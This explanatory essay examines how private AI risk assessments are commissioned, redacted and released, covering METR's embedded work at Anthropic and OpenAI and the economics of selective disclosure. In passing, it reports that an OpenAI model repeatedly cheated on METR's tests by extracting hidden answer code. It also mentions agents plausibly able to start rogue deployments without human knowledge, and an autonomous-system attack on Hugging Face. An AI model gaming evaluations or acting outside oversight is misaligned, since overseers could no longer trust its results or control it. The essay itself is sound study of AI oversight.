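# Proprietary AI Risk Assessments and the Shared Picture of Risk

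## What private risk assessments are and who sees them

A private, or proprietary, risk assessment is a study of how likely something is to cause harm, and how much. The full text goes only to the party that commissioned it, which may not be the party that pays, and to readers whom that party chooses. Insurers, lenders and companies worried about network intruders have bought such studies for decades. More recently, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to let outside organisations, known as third-party assessors, test their models or review their claims about the models' risks. These assessors often see far more than they are allowed to publish.

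From August to October 2026, a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, worked inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The team wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It reviewed internal data on benchmarks (standard tests of ability), computing power, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews with staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic holds the complete assessment. The public version, released that November, is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It includes a good deal of supporting analysis, but Anthropic cut a majority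 of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### The estimate, the method, the evidence and the test items

An assessor or a company can separately release or withhold four parts of an assessment: the estimate, the method, the evidence and the test items. The estimate in this case was a rate of about two, though Bot Mutiny adds that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. METR's method was to compare the growth of a composite benchmark score before and after October 2025, then weigh the result against interviews and internal records. The evidence included the scores of unreleased models and the researchers' accounts of what had changed. The test items are the questions and tasks that produced the scores.

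Test items differ from other kinds of evidence because the assessor, not the developer, usually has reason to hide them. A developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them, and a high score then means very little. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for regular outside audits of AI developers, calls for safeguards against such gaming. Buck, of the research group Redwood Research, sorts assessments partly by whose secrets are protected. Tests for dangerous capabilities protect the assessor's secrets, while a test of a company's computer security protects the company's.

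Organizations often publish some parts of a risk assessment without the others. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 writing on the risks of automated research, it noted that Anthropic relied heavily on internal test suites, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and an internal survey of model use. Anthropic had published its estimate and summaries of the results. METR disclosed more about its own investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It published an appendix on method but no prompts or code, as Ajeya Cotra, writing as a member of METR, acknowledges in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026).

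Buck judges whether a report withholds something that matters by asking whether its conclusion relies on facts the report does not state. This test includes quite mild cases. In June 2026, METR (2026) judged from its own tests that Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, was roughly in line with past trends. It added that a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic supported this conclusion, but did not describe that evidence there.

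### Degrees of disclosure

The text of an assessment can travel different distances. From most closed to most open:

1. Known only to the commissioning party. Outsiders may not even learn that the assessment exists. METR (2026), in an account of its confidentiality rules, explains that its staff refer to an unreleased model only by an animal codename, and that even confirming a lack of access can give something away.
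2. Shared with chosen recipients, such as a board, an investor or an outside reviewer. Early in 2026 Anthropic gave METR (2026) an unredacted copy of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and prepared a redacted version for the public.
3. Filed with a regulator. An official with legal powers can read the text and ask questions about it, though the public may see nothing. Brundage and colleagues would send full audit reports to boards, executives and "in some cases" regulators, with summaries or redacted versions for everyone else.
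4. Conclusions published. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the document that accompanies the model's release, has one sentence on outside tests of the model's research ability: they "produced findings consistent with this determination". The summary for Claude Mythos 5.1, three weeks earlier, had a nearly identical sentence that named METR, though in that case METR also released a short account of its own.
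5. Redacted report published. The text comes out with passages removed, for commercial reasons or for safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, in which the company itself argues how large the risks from its models are, appeared in this form.
6. Full report published. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed one part of that document for METR. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, and did neither.

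This ranking concerns the text, and a fully public text can still rely on private information. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report. Outsiders can follow all of their reasoning but cannot test some of its premises.

A public version can also carry a more confident estimate than the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the August Risk Report. In public, Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its researchers' work substantially, but by less than a factor of two. In private, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. Readers of the public statement could not tell how close the estimate was to two. METR, which had read the private version, agreed in its *Review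 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Different readers can have different degrees of access to the same assessment, and people disagree about who should have which. In late November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the business and science committee of the British House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR assessment. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White said the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that removing it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, granting that there was a case against publication but asking for a confidential copy by 11 December,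 which would make the committee one of the chosen recipients. Anthropic's stated worry that rivals would learn something applies much less to a committee that keeps its copy confidential, though every additional reader is another possible source of leaks.

### Calibration, peer scrutiny and comparability

Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives each of 200 events a 10% chance, about 20 of them should happen; if 60 do, the forecaster has been understating the danger.

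Peer scrutiny means that experts independent of an assessment's author and subject examine its evidence and reasoning. METR's benchmark analysis gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, but other reasonable analytical choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. A statistician with all the underlying scores could argue for one end of that range.

Two assessments are comparable when a difference in their results reflects a difference in risk, not in method or scope. Suppose one developer reports a 1% chance of a serious accident and another reports 3%. If the first counted only products on sale and the second also counted models used inside the company, a reader cannot tell from the numbers which developer's risk is higher.

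Risk estimates can be well calibrated, open to peer scrutiny or comparable with one another without having all three properties. An insurer's in-house forecaster might keep every storm forecast private and still be well calibrated, with storms over several decades occurring about as often as predicted. A published argument about an AI catastrophe might have dozens of expert critics but no measurable calibration, because measuring calibration requires a set of forecasts with known outcomes, and there are none for a disaster that has never happened. Two credit ratings can be comparable because they follow the same method, yet both understate losses.

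Secrecy affects accuracy, peer scrutiny and comparability differently. A secret estimate can be just as accurate as a published one, but outsiders can't find out whether it was. Secrecy limits peer scrutiny most directly, because whoever commissions the assessment decides which experts may see it. Openness alone doesn't make assessments comparable. In its pilot study of four developers, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR tried not to invite salient comparisons between the companies. Buck thinks this can be a sensible tradeoff, because a developer that expects an unflattering ranking has more reason to withhold private information.

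### The shared picture of risk

The shared picture of risk is the set of estimates and evidence that people across a field can all see, cite and check. It is much smaller than what insiders collectively know. In METR's pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved what could be published, and METR then wrote one public report. Its main finding was that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made them highly robust. Anyone can now cite that finding, but a safety researcher at Google still cannot read the private report on Meta, and METR cannot freely discuss what it learned by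 comparing the private reports.

People with inside knowledge also have to stay out of some public conversations. In its confidentiality policy, METR lists easy mistakes for staff to make, including forecasting on public prediction markets about topics on which they may have inside information. The rule is reasonable, but it means the odds on those markets don't reflect the judgement of some of the best-informed people.

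Cotra argues that the field lacks a shared understanding of the current risk that humans lose control of AI, and that it needs one before it can write safety standards. Part of her case is that competitors find it socially and legally awkward to exchange details in private, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from what each publishes. When a company keeps its evidence private, neither the public nor the engineers at rival companies who could try the same measures see it.

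Brundage and colleagues doubt that publication alone can produce well-founded trust, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They would have auditors read the private material and publish conclusions that others can rely on. Cotra also accepts some redaction and that readers must trust assessors not to lie, but she does not want readers to have to trust the assessor's judgement on hard scientific questions. By her standard, METR's headline figure for Anthropic is only partly shared knowledge, because few of the people who can cite it can check its basis.

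### Catastrophe modellers, credit raters and security consultants

Other industries have used private risk assessments for much longer. Catastrophe modellers license software that simulates many possible hurricanes, earthquakes or floods and estimates the insured losses from each. Their customers are mainly insurers and reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. Customers see results for their own portfolios, but the modelling firm normally keeps the code and much of the underlying data private.

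Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay, usually with letters. Typically, the borrower pays for the grade and the agency publishes it for investors. The exception is the private letter rating, which goes only to its buyer and chosen recipients.

Penetration testers are security consultants who break into a client's systems with the client's permission and write down how they did it. Normally only the client reads the full report, because the unrepaired flaws it lists could help someone else break in. A customer or an insurer might see a summary.

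### Secrecy is not the same as conflict of interest

Whether an assessment is private and whether its subject paid for it are separate questions. Privacy concerns who can read the assessment, while a conflict of interest exists when the assessor stands to gain or lose by what it finds. An ordinary credit rating, for example, is public, but its subject paid for it. METR's work at Anthropic was closer to the reverse. METR took no payment, Bot Mutiny reports, though Anthropic supplied free tokens (units of model use) for the work, and much of the key evidence stayed hidden. METR also assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text (METR, 2026).

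Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes the condition that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. But an assessor with no financial stake may still have a conflict of interest, because it may need the company to grant it access again. After its pilot, METR wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with the companies, that it had set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and that it had sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It still stood by its conclusions.

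A conflict of interest biases an assessment towards what its subject would like to hear. Secrecy hides errors of every kind, including honest mistakes and exaggerated alarms, from people who might catch them, and it introduces bias only when someone chooses what to release based on what the assessment found. Publishing a report does not change who paid for it, and a report with a different funder can still be secret. But publication makes a conflict easier to spot. Cotra argues that when evaluators have to set out their evidence and methods, outsiders can tell which of them are competent, and companies find it much harder to get away with hiring friendly ones.

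## How assessments of AI companies are commissioned, cleared and released

An outside assessor's freedom to publish depends mostly on the agreement it signs with the company before the work starts. Those agreements changed quickly in 2026. In June, METR needed OpenAI's approval to post a short assessment of a single model. By the end of November, both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let assessors work inside their companies, with more access and a clearer right to tell readers about anything the company cut.

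### One assessment from start to finish

The June assessment concerned GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of work that OpenAI asks outsiders to do. Some teams test a model with their own methods, others review OpenAI's methods, and specialists try the model on realistic tasks in their field and score how much it helps.

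The kind of work outside assessors do limits what they can find. Before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI retrained them to be as dangerous as possible and measured the result. Few organisations outside the big developers could have run that experiment, so OpenAI asked assessors to critique it instead of repeating it. They were therefore limited to checking an experiment that OpenAI had designed and run, though they did get some of the procedure changed. OpenAI published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest.

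METR had more freedom with Sol because it chose the tests. OpenAI probably had little financial influence over METR, too. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or free use of its models, though some decline. It says payment never depends on the result. METR is funded by donations, though AI companies give it access and tokens.

For the Sol assessment, OpenAI gave METR access to the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. All of this access was through an API, which let METR query the models without holding copies of them. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire from METR's earlier pilot study and described incidents in which the model had misbehaved inside the company.

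METR then tried to measure Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model kept cheating. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours with an enormous margin of error if it excluded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

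The draft then went to OpenAI's communications and legal team, which had to review and approve it. METR had signed what it calls a standard non-disclosure agreement, and had an informal understanding that the reviewers would look for confidential information and not judge its conclusions about safety. METR reports that the review did not lead it to change any conclusion or even the tone. But it also told readers that OpenAI could legally have stopped it from publishing any judgement of risk based on private information. For that reason, METR did not want the public to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, although it thought the exercise was an excellent step forward.

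This caveat matters more for Sol than for a model with a clean test result, because METR's own measurement had failed and its judgement relied on scores from OpenAI. If those scores were still private when METR finished its draft, the contract would have allowed OpenAI to block the main conclusion. There is no sign that OpenAI considered doing so, but readers have to rely on its restraint and on METR's account of it.

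### What OpenAI's contracts allow

OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers in November 2025. The excerpts show how an ordinary confidentiality clause can cover an assessor's own findings, though they come from more than one contract and the Sol agreement may have differed.

Under the terms in one excerpt, the assessor may use its work for research and academic publication if the use is non-commercial, OpenAI approves it in writing, and it discloses none of OpenAI's confidential information without permission. Confidential information covers unreleased models and everything they output, including any work that the assessor "created or discovered" by using them, so an assessor's discovery of a dangerous ability in an unreleased model is itself OpenAI's confidential information.

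Releasing the model partly loosens the restriction. Another excerpt exempts research results from the version OpenAI has made generally available, but results from earlier versions still need written approval. An assessor under this clause could repeat its tests on the released model and publish those results. It might not be able to publish a comparison with the version it saw before release, which readers would need to judge whether OpenAI's last round of safety work made any difference. The same excerpt lifts most confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the model will usually be obsolete.

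One of the contracts also makes its own terms confidential. Without OpenAI's permission, an assessor bound by that clause couldn't tell readers what it had agreed to, so it couldn't explain why something was missing. OpenAI partly fixed this by publishing the excerpts.

OpenAI says it reviews assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. These are quite different powers, because a lawyer can usually tell whether a sentence contains a secret, but whether the sentence is true may be the whole question in dispute in a risk assessment. METR's informal understanding with OpenAI over Sol was narrower and limited the review to secrets.

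In practice the cuts have sometimes been small. OpenAI reviewed METR's 2025 report on GPT-5, and readers know what was redacted because someone asked on the forum LessWrong. Sato, replying for METR, said the redactions covered details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August. Sato wrote that none of them had affected METR's conclusions or tone.

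Assessors also have their own confidentiality rules. Under the policy in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), staff sort information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed". The policy covers information about AI companies' models, METR's relationships with those companies, and METR's funding. Some details of an assessment are therefore kept from outsiders by both the company's contract and the assessor's precautions against breaking it.

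### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment. It also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he made the promise after details emerged of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems.

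OpenAI then published its own view of what assessors should do. The company wanted them to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is managing the risks of an activity adequately (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Assessors would ask whether the evidence held up and whether OpenAI's staff had kept to the conditions in the argument. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

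Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six would work in Anthropic's offices, on company equipment, with access to internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) stresses that they could publish their conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. The company could, however, require some redactions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and gives its other evaluators less access and more limited publication rights than METR.

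The new terms differed greatly from Anthropic's earlier ones. Five days after the announcement, METR published its review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report, which it had agreed to write under the earlier terms, including the veto. Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback, none of which altered a conclusion, and expected METR's later work to be done under different terms.

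OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Two of them, Transluce and Apollo Research, have described their terms in some detail. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave. Apollo Research specialises in testing whether models scheme against their developers. The table sets their terms beside METR's arrangements with OpenAI in June and with Anthropic in the autumn.

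| Term | METR at OpenAI, June | METR at Anthropic, autumn | Transluce at OpenAI, November | Apollo Research at OpenAI, November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment | METR relies on donations; companies supply access and tokens | None; Anthropic supplied tokens | None; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace | — |
| Access | One model in two versions, through an API | "Employee-like", including internal tools | A handful of models and selected internal tests, for six weeks | Selected models, training records and approved staff, for four months |
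| Review | OpenAI had to approve the text | No veto | OpenAI receives the report in advance | OpenAI may ask for cuts before publication |
| Redaction | OpenAI could block conclusions that depended on non-public information | Non-public information | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |
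| Delay | OpenAI could withhold approval | — | OpenAI may request one | OpenAI may request one |
| Right to disclose cuts | METR described the review and its effect | Yes, and whether findings depended on them | Yes, if they meaningfully affected the conclusions | Yes, and how they affected the conclusions |

The loss of the veto is the clearest improvement, but it protects an assessor's conclusions better than the evidence for them. In its November reports, METR describes Anthropic's right to remove material as covering "any non-public information", and nearly everything an embedded assessor learns is non-public. A company with that right can leave a conclusion intact while removing most of the evidence for it, as largely happened with METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating.

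Transluce's staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the agreement doesn't let them publish any results about such models. The public report will therefore cover only released models, which other researchers can already test to some extent. Transluce's findings about the internal model will go to OpenAI and, as part of the complete findings, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

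That committee also hears appeals. If Transluce objects to a redaction or a refusal of access, it goes first to its contact at OpenAI, and can then appeal to executives and the committee, or to the committee directly. This helps Transluce because it can go beyond its daily contact, and the committee is supposed to be independent of management. But everyone who hears the appeal belongs to OpenAI or its foundation. OpenAI also approves which Transluce employees take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

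Under Apollo's most unusual term, its staff can't publish anything based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Apollo adds that it may tell readers when OpenAI has declined to attest to something and how that limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule has a sensible purpose, because an engineer's offhand remark can be wrong and publishing it could mislead people. But it also gives OpenAI a say over whether Apollo can publish the kind of evidence least likely to appear in a company's documents.

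OpenAI also controls which employees talk to Apollo. NPR reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's staff, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thought the interviews mattered because employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to people who weren't on the list, that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

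Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's promise but is glad they exist, since OpenAI signed them voluntarily. That seems fair. The terms the assessors signed are a better basis for judging these assessments than the phrase "employee-like access", which suggests they will see much more than they will.

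The other two assessors at OpenAI have very different roles under the same programme. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. OpenAI chose the run, and METR sets its own priorities within it. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish what it learns. To Mowshowitz this looks a lot like contract work. Calling both companies "embedded assessors" hides the difference between checking a company's claims and helping it build a better model, although the second may also be useful.

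### METR's redaction statements

In an approach to transparency set out on 14 October 2026, METR reserves the right to disclose whether a company used its redaction rights and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR puts a short summary of the redactions at the top of each report.

The summaries from that autumn differ in what they report about redactions. The misalignment review had none. For its review of Anthropic's section on automated research, METR said it had described every redaction important to its conclusions. The acceleration assessment had lost so much of its evidence that METR went further and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

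Readers who know that METR always includes a summary of redactions can learn something from one that reports no problems. If METR mentioned redactions only when it felt strongly about them, silence could mean either that nothing was missing or that METR had decided not to object. The policy also discourages companies from removing findings because they are embarrassing. A company can still remove such a finding if it rests on non-public information, but METR can then announce that something important was removed.

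This practice grew out of more improvised ones. In its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) compared the unredacted report with the public one and assessed Anthropic's cuts on four criteria, including their general scope and whether METR agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them. METR also tried to mark each place where its conclusions drew on non-public evidence. Such a review is more useful to readers than a notice that text was removed, because someone who has seen the text gives an opinion on whether it needed to be hidden.

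A redaction statement has limits. METR decides what counts as a significant dependence, and an outsider who weighs evidence differently cannot redo that judgement. Some of the redactions in the acceleration assessment were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to withhold. The statement also covers only material that the assessor saw, so a company that wants to avoid a notice that a finding was redacted can refuse the access that would have produced the finding.

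Transluce has partly closed this gap. During the pilot, it can ask OpenAI for more access, and it will report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It will also record its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. If other assessors did the same, readers could compare the conditions behind two reports without piecing them together from blog posts and footnotes. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain its conditions and limits publicly as essential to its own pilot. Under the 2025 clause that made the contract confidential, Apollo would have needed permission to do so.

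### When the commissioning party does the publishing

Many assessments reach the public only as a summary written by the company that commissioned them. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, asked AI companies which outside organisations had tested their models before release. OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the US and British government AI safety institutes. The company had given outside assessors both early versions and final launch candidates of its o3 model.

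OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, in *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), that it reports assessors' findings in its own system cards "where possible and relevant". That commitment leaves OpenAI to judge relevance and doesn't establish that an assessor may publish a finding OpenAI has left out. Contract excerpts that appeared later in 2025 state that assessors may publish more detailed work of their own after OpenAI has reviewed and approved it.

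Governments also withhold results, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with trade secrets. In October 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, helped run a red-teaming exercise at a security conference in Virginia, in which researchers attacked AI systems to find their weaknesses. Over two days the teams found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave and exposed shortcomings in NIST's guidance on AI risk. WIRED revealed in August 2025 that NIST had written a report on the exercise but had not published it. People familiar with the matter told the magazine that the agency had feared a clash with the incoming Trump administration.

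Companies could have used that report to test their own systems, and other experts could have argued with its criticism of the guidance. A redaction statement would not have alerted them to the study, because such statements accompany published reports. They learned of it from a journalist, about ten months after the exercise.

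## Which assessments reach the public

The public sees an unrepresentative sample of the AI risk assessments that exist. In theory, a company should gain little by withholding an assessment, because readers would assume the worst about any developer that kept quiet, and every developer with something better to report would therefore publish. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made this argument separately in 1981, about sellers who know more than buyers do about the quality of their goods, but it often fails in practice.

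### Why silence should be bad news

Suppose an outside assessor gives every company a safety score from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with each score equally likely. A company can publish its score or say nothing, but it can't lie. If readers assumed that silent companies were average, they would treat silence as a 3, so companies with a 4 or a 5 would publish. That would leave only scores of 1, 2 and 3 in the silent group and lower its average to 2, so companies with a 3 would publish too. The average would then fall to 1.5, and companies with a 2 would publish. Economists call this process unravelling. It ends with companies that scored a 1, which gain nothing by publishing, so readers can infer that any silent company scored a 1.

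The argument that companies will voluntarily publish even poor scores depends on strong premises. Published scores have to be truthful, and publishing them must not harm the company. Readers have to know that the company has a score and assume that it is poor if it isn't published. AI companies can often point to a real harm from publishing, such as giving away trade secrets. That gives them an innocent reason for silence, so readers can't infer as much from it.

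Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that companies can withhold bad information when readers don't know whether it exists. Suppose half of the companies in the example have never commissioned an assessment, and outsiders can't tell which half. Companies with a 1 or a 2 can hide among those without a score. About seven in ten silent companies have no assessment and average a 3, so readers treat silence as a score of roughly 2.6. A company with a 2 therefore does better by staying silent than by publishing. The published scores average 4, although the true average is 3. If only one company in ten lacked an assessment, readers would treat silence as about 1.7, and only companies with a 1 would stay silent. The NIST red-teaming report stayed hidden in much the same way, because few outsiders knew it existed.

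Readers may also be too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a laboratory game very like the example. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to a receiver, who then guessed it. The sender couldn't lie. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the receiver guessed high. Every receiver knew that the sender had a number, so Dye's problem didn't arise, and receivers should have taken silence to mean a 1.

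Senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough when a sender reported nothing. The senders' stated beliefs about what receivers would do were accurate on average and strongly predicted how much the senders withheld. The problem appeared when players did not get repeated feedback. Readers of AI risk assessments get very little such feedback, because they rarely find out what a withheld report contained.

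### Shopping among assessors

A company can also commission several assessments and publish only the most favourable one. In credit markets, this is called rating shopping. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2015) models it in a market with honest rating agencies and rational investors. An issuer wants to sell investors a claim on a project, and at first knows no more about the project than they do. It can buy ratings from two agencies, one after the other, and then choose which ratings to show investors. Each agency reports what it finds, but its finding may be wrong.

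The result depends on whether investors can see which agencies the issuer approached. If they can, the unravelling argument applies to each rating. Investors would assume that any missing rating was bad, so the issuer publishes every rating it bought and there is no bias. If the issuer can hide its contacts, investors who see one rating don't know whether it is the only one or the better of two. Dye assumes this kind of uncertainty, whereas here it arises because issuers have a reason to shop for ratings.

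Suppose half of all projects are good and each agency is right 80% of the time. A single high rating makes a project 80% likely to be good, but if the issuer is also hiding a low rating, the chance is only 50%. An investor who sees one high rating has to use an estimate in between, which is too low for issuers that bought only one rating and too high for those that hid a low one.

Investors in the model therefore pay the right price on average but misprice particular projects, and issuers sometimes profit by selling them projects that should not have gone ahead. Secrecy also leaves issuers as a group worse off. They can't convince investors that they haven't shopped for ratings, so they buy more ratings than they need, and the agencies collect the extra fees.

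There is some evidence that real borrowers behave this way. Kronlund (2020), in *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, estimated which agencies tended to be generous to which firms. New corporate bonds were more likely to carry ratings from agencies that were generous to the issuer, especially when the bond had only one rating. Issuers also often delayed less favourable ratings until after they had sold the bond. The pattern was strongest for complex bonds that were hard to rate, which is worrying for AI because its assessors have much more room to disagree.

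Shopping differs from the more familiar worry that assessors please the clients who pay them. In *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, Herpfer and Maturana isolated the second effect by following the same pairs of agency and borrower over time. They studied loans whose interest rates rise when the borrower's rating falls. When a downgrade would cost the borrower one standard deviation more, the agency was about 26% less likely to make it. Shopping can't explain that result, because the borrower had already chosen its agency. Even if no agency had a financial interest in its ratings, a borrower could still shop for one that overrated it by honest mistake.

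### The lowest of several estimates

Assessors can make very large honest mistakes when they estimate the risk of something that has never happened. Suppose the true chance of some AI accident is 1%, and assessors' errors are independent, lean neither high nor low on a logarithmic scale, and have a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude. About two-thirds of estimates would then fall between 0.3% and 3.2%. Suppose the company also releases only the lowest estimate.

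The lowest of three draws from a normal distribution is on average 0.846 standard deviations below the mean. If the standard deviation is half an order of magnitude, that is 0.423 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 2.65. For five draws, the average shortfall is 1.163 standard deviations, or a factor of about 3.8.

| Assessments commissioned | Typical published estimate | Understatement |
| --- | --- | --- |
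| 1 | 1% | None |
| 2 | 0.52% | 1.9-fold |
| 3 | 0.38% | 2.65-fold |
| 5 | 0.26% | 3.8-fold |
| 10 | 0.17% | 5.9-fold |

This is an illustration, not a measurement of what AI companies do. Their assessors would probably share some errors, since they often use similar tests and rely on the same company for information. If half the variance in their errors were shared, the understatement with three assessors would fall to about 2.0-fold. Shared errors reduce what a company gains by shopping among assessors, but they are harder to discover because comparing the assessors' estimates wouldn't reveal them.

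Even if the other two stayed secret, a reader who knew that the company had commissioned three independent assessments could remove the average bias by multiplying the published figure by 2.65. The corrected figure would still have a typical error of 0.37 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.29 for an average of all three.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now run by LMArena, is a public leaderboard of AI models. Anyone can enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into a score for each model. The scores measure what users like rather than how dangerous a model is, but the leaderboard illustrates how AI developers can choose which private results to publish.

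Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately on Chatbot Arena and publish the score of only one. They analysed data on about two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers. To identify the anonymous models, they also collected a smaller sample from the site between January and March 2025. In that sample, Meta had 27 private versions, all tested shortly before it released Llama 4, while Google had 10 and academic laboratories had none. Counting the site's separate leaderboard for vision models brought Meta's total to 43.

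Singh and colleagues couldn't see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they ran an experiment with models from Cohere, the company where several of them worked. They submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the site that they were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which Cohere had considered strong candidates for release. Those scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

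The gap between the identical copies was due to chance, and its size isn't very surprising, because each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. With margins that wide, the best of 27 identical models would on average score about 20 points too high. More votes would shrink both the margins and this overestimate. The gap between the two different versions is harder to interpret, because some of it may also have been chance, but one version may really have been better. A company that tests two models and releases the better one isn't misleading anybody about the model it releases.

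The size of the advantage is disputed. In their simulations, Singh and colleagues put the gain at about 50 points for 20 versions in one passage and about 100 points for just 10 versions in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the numbers behind the claimed 100-point gain had nothing to do with Chatbot Arena. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical criticism, explains that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose assumed width determined the answer. It also reports a simulation of 50 identical submissions, run with the site's own method, that found a negligible difference. These objections are a good reason to ignore the 100-point figure, but they don't show how much a company gains by choosing among versions that differ.

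LMArena also defended its policy by saying that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison replied that companies could still enter dozens of models and quietly withdraw those that did poorly. He said this rewarded them for gaming the system and hid useful information about how well they were doing. I think Willison is right about the information, because a company that got one good model from 27 attempts has a different record from one that succeeded the first time, even if their published scores are equal.

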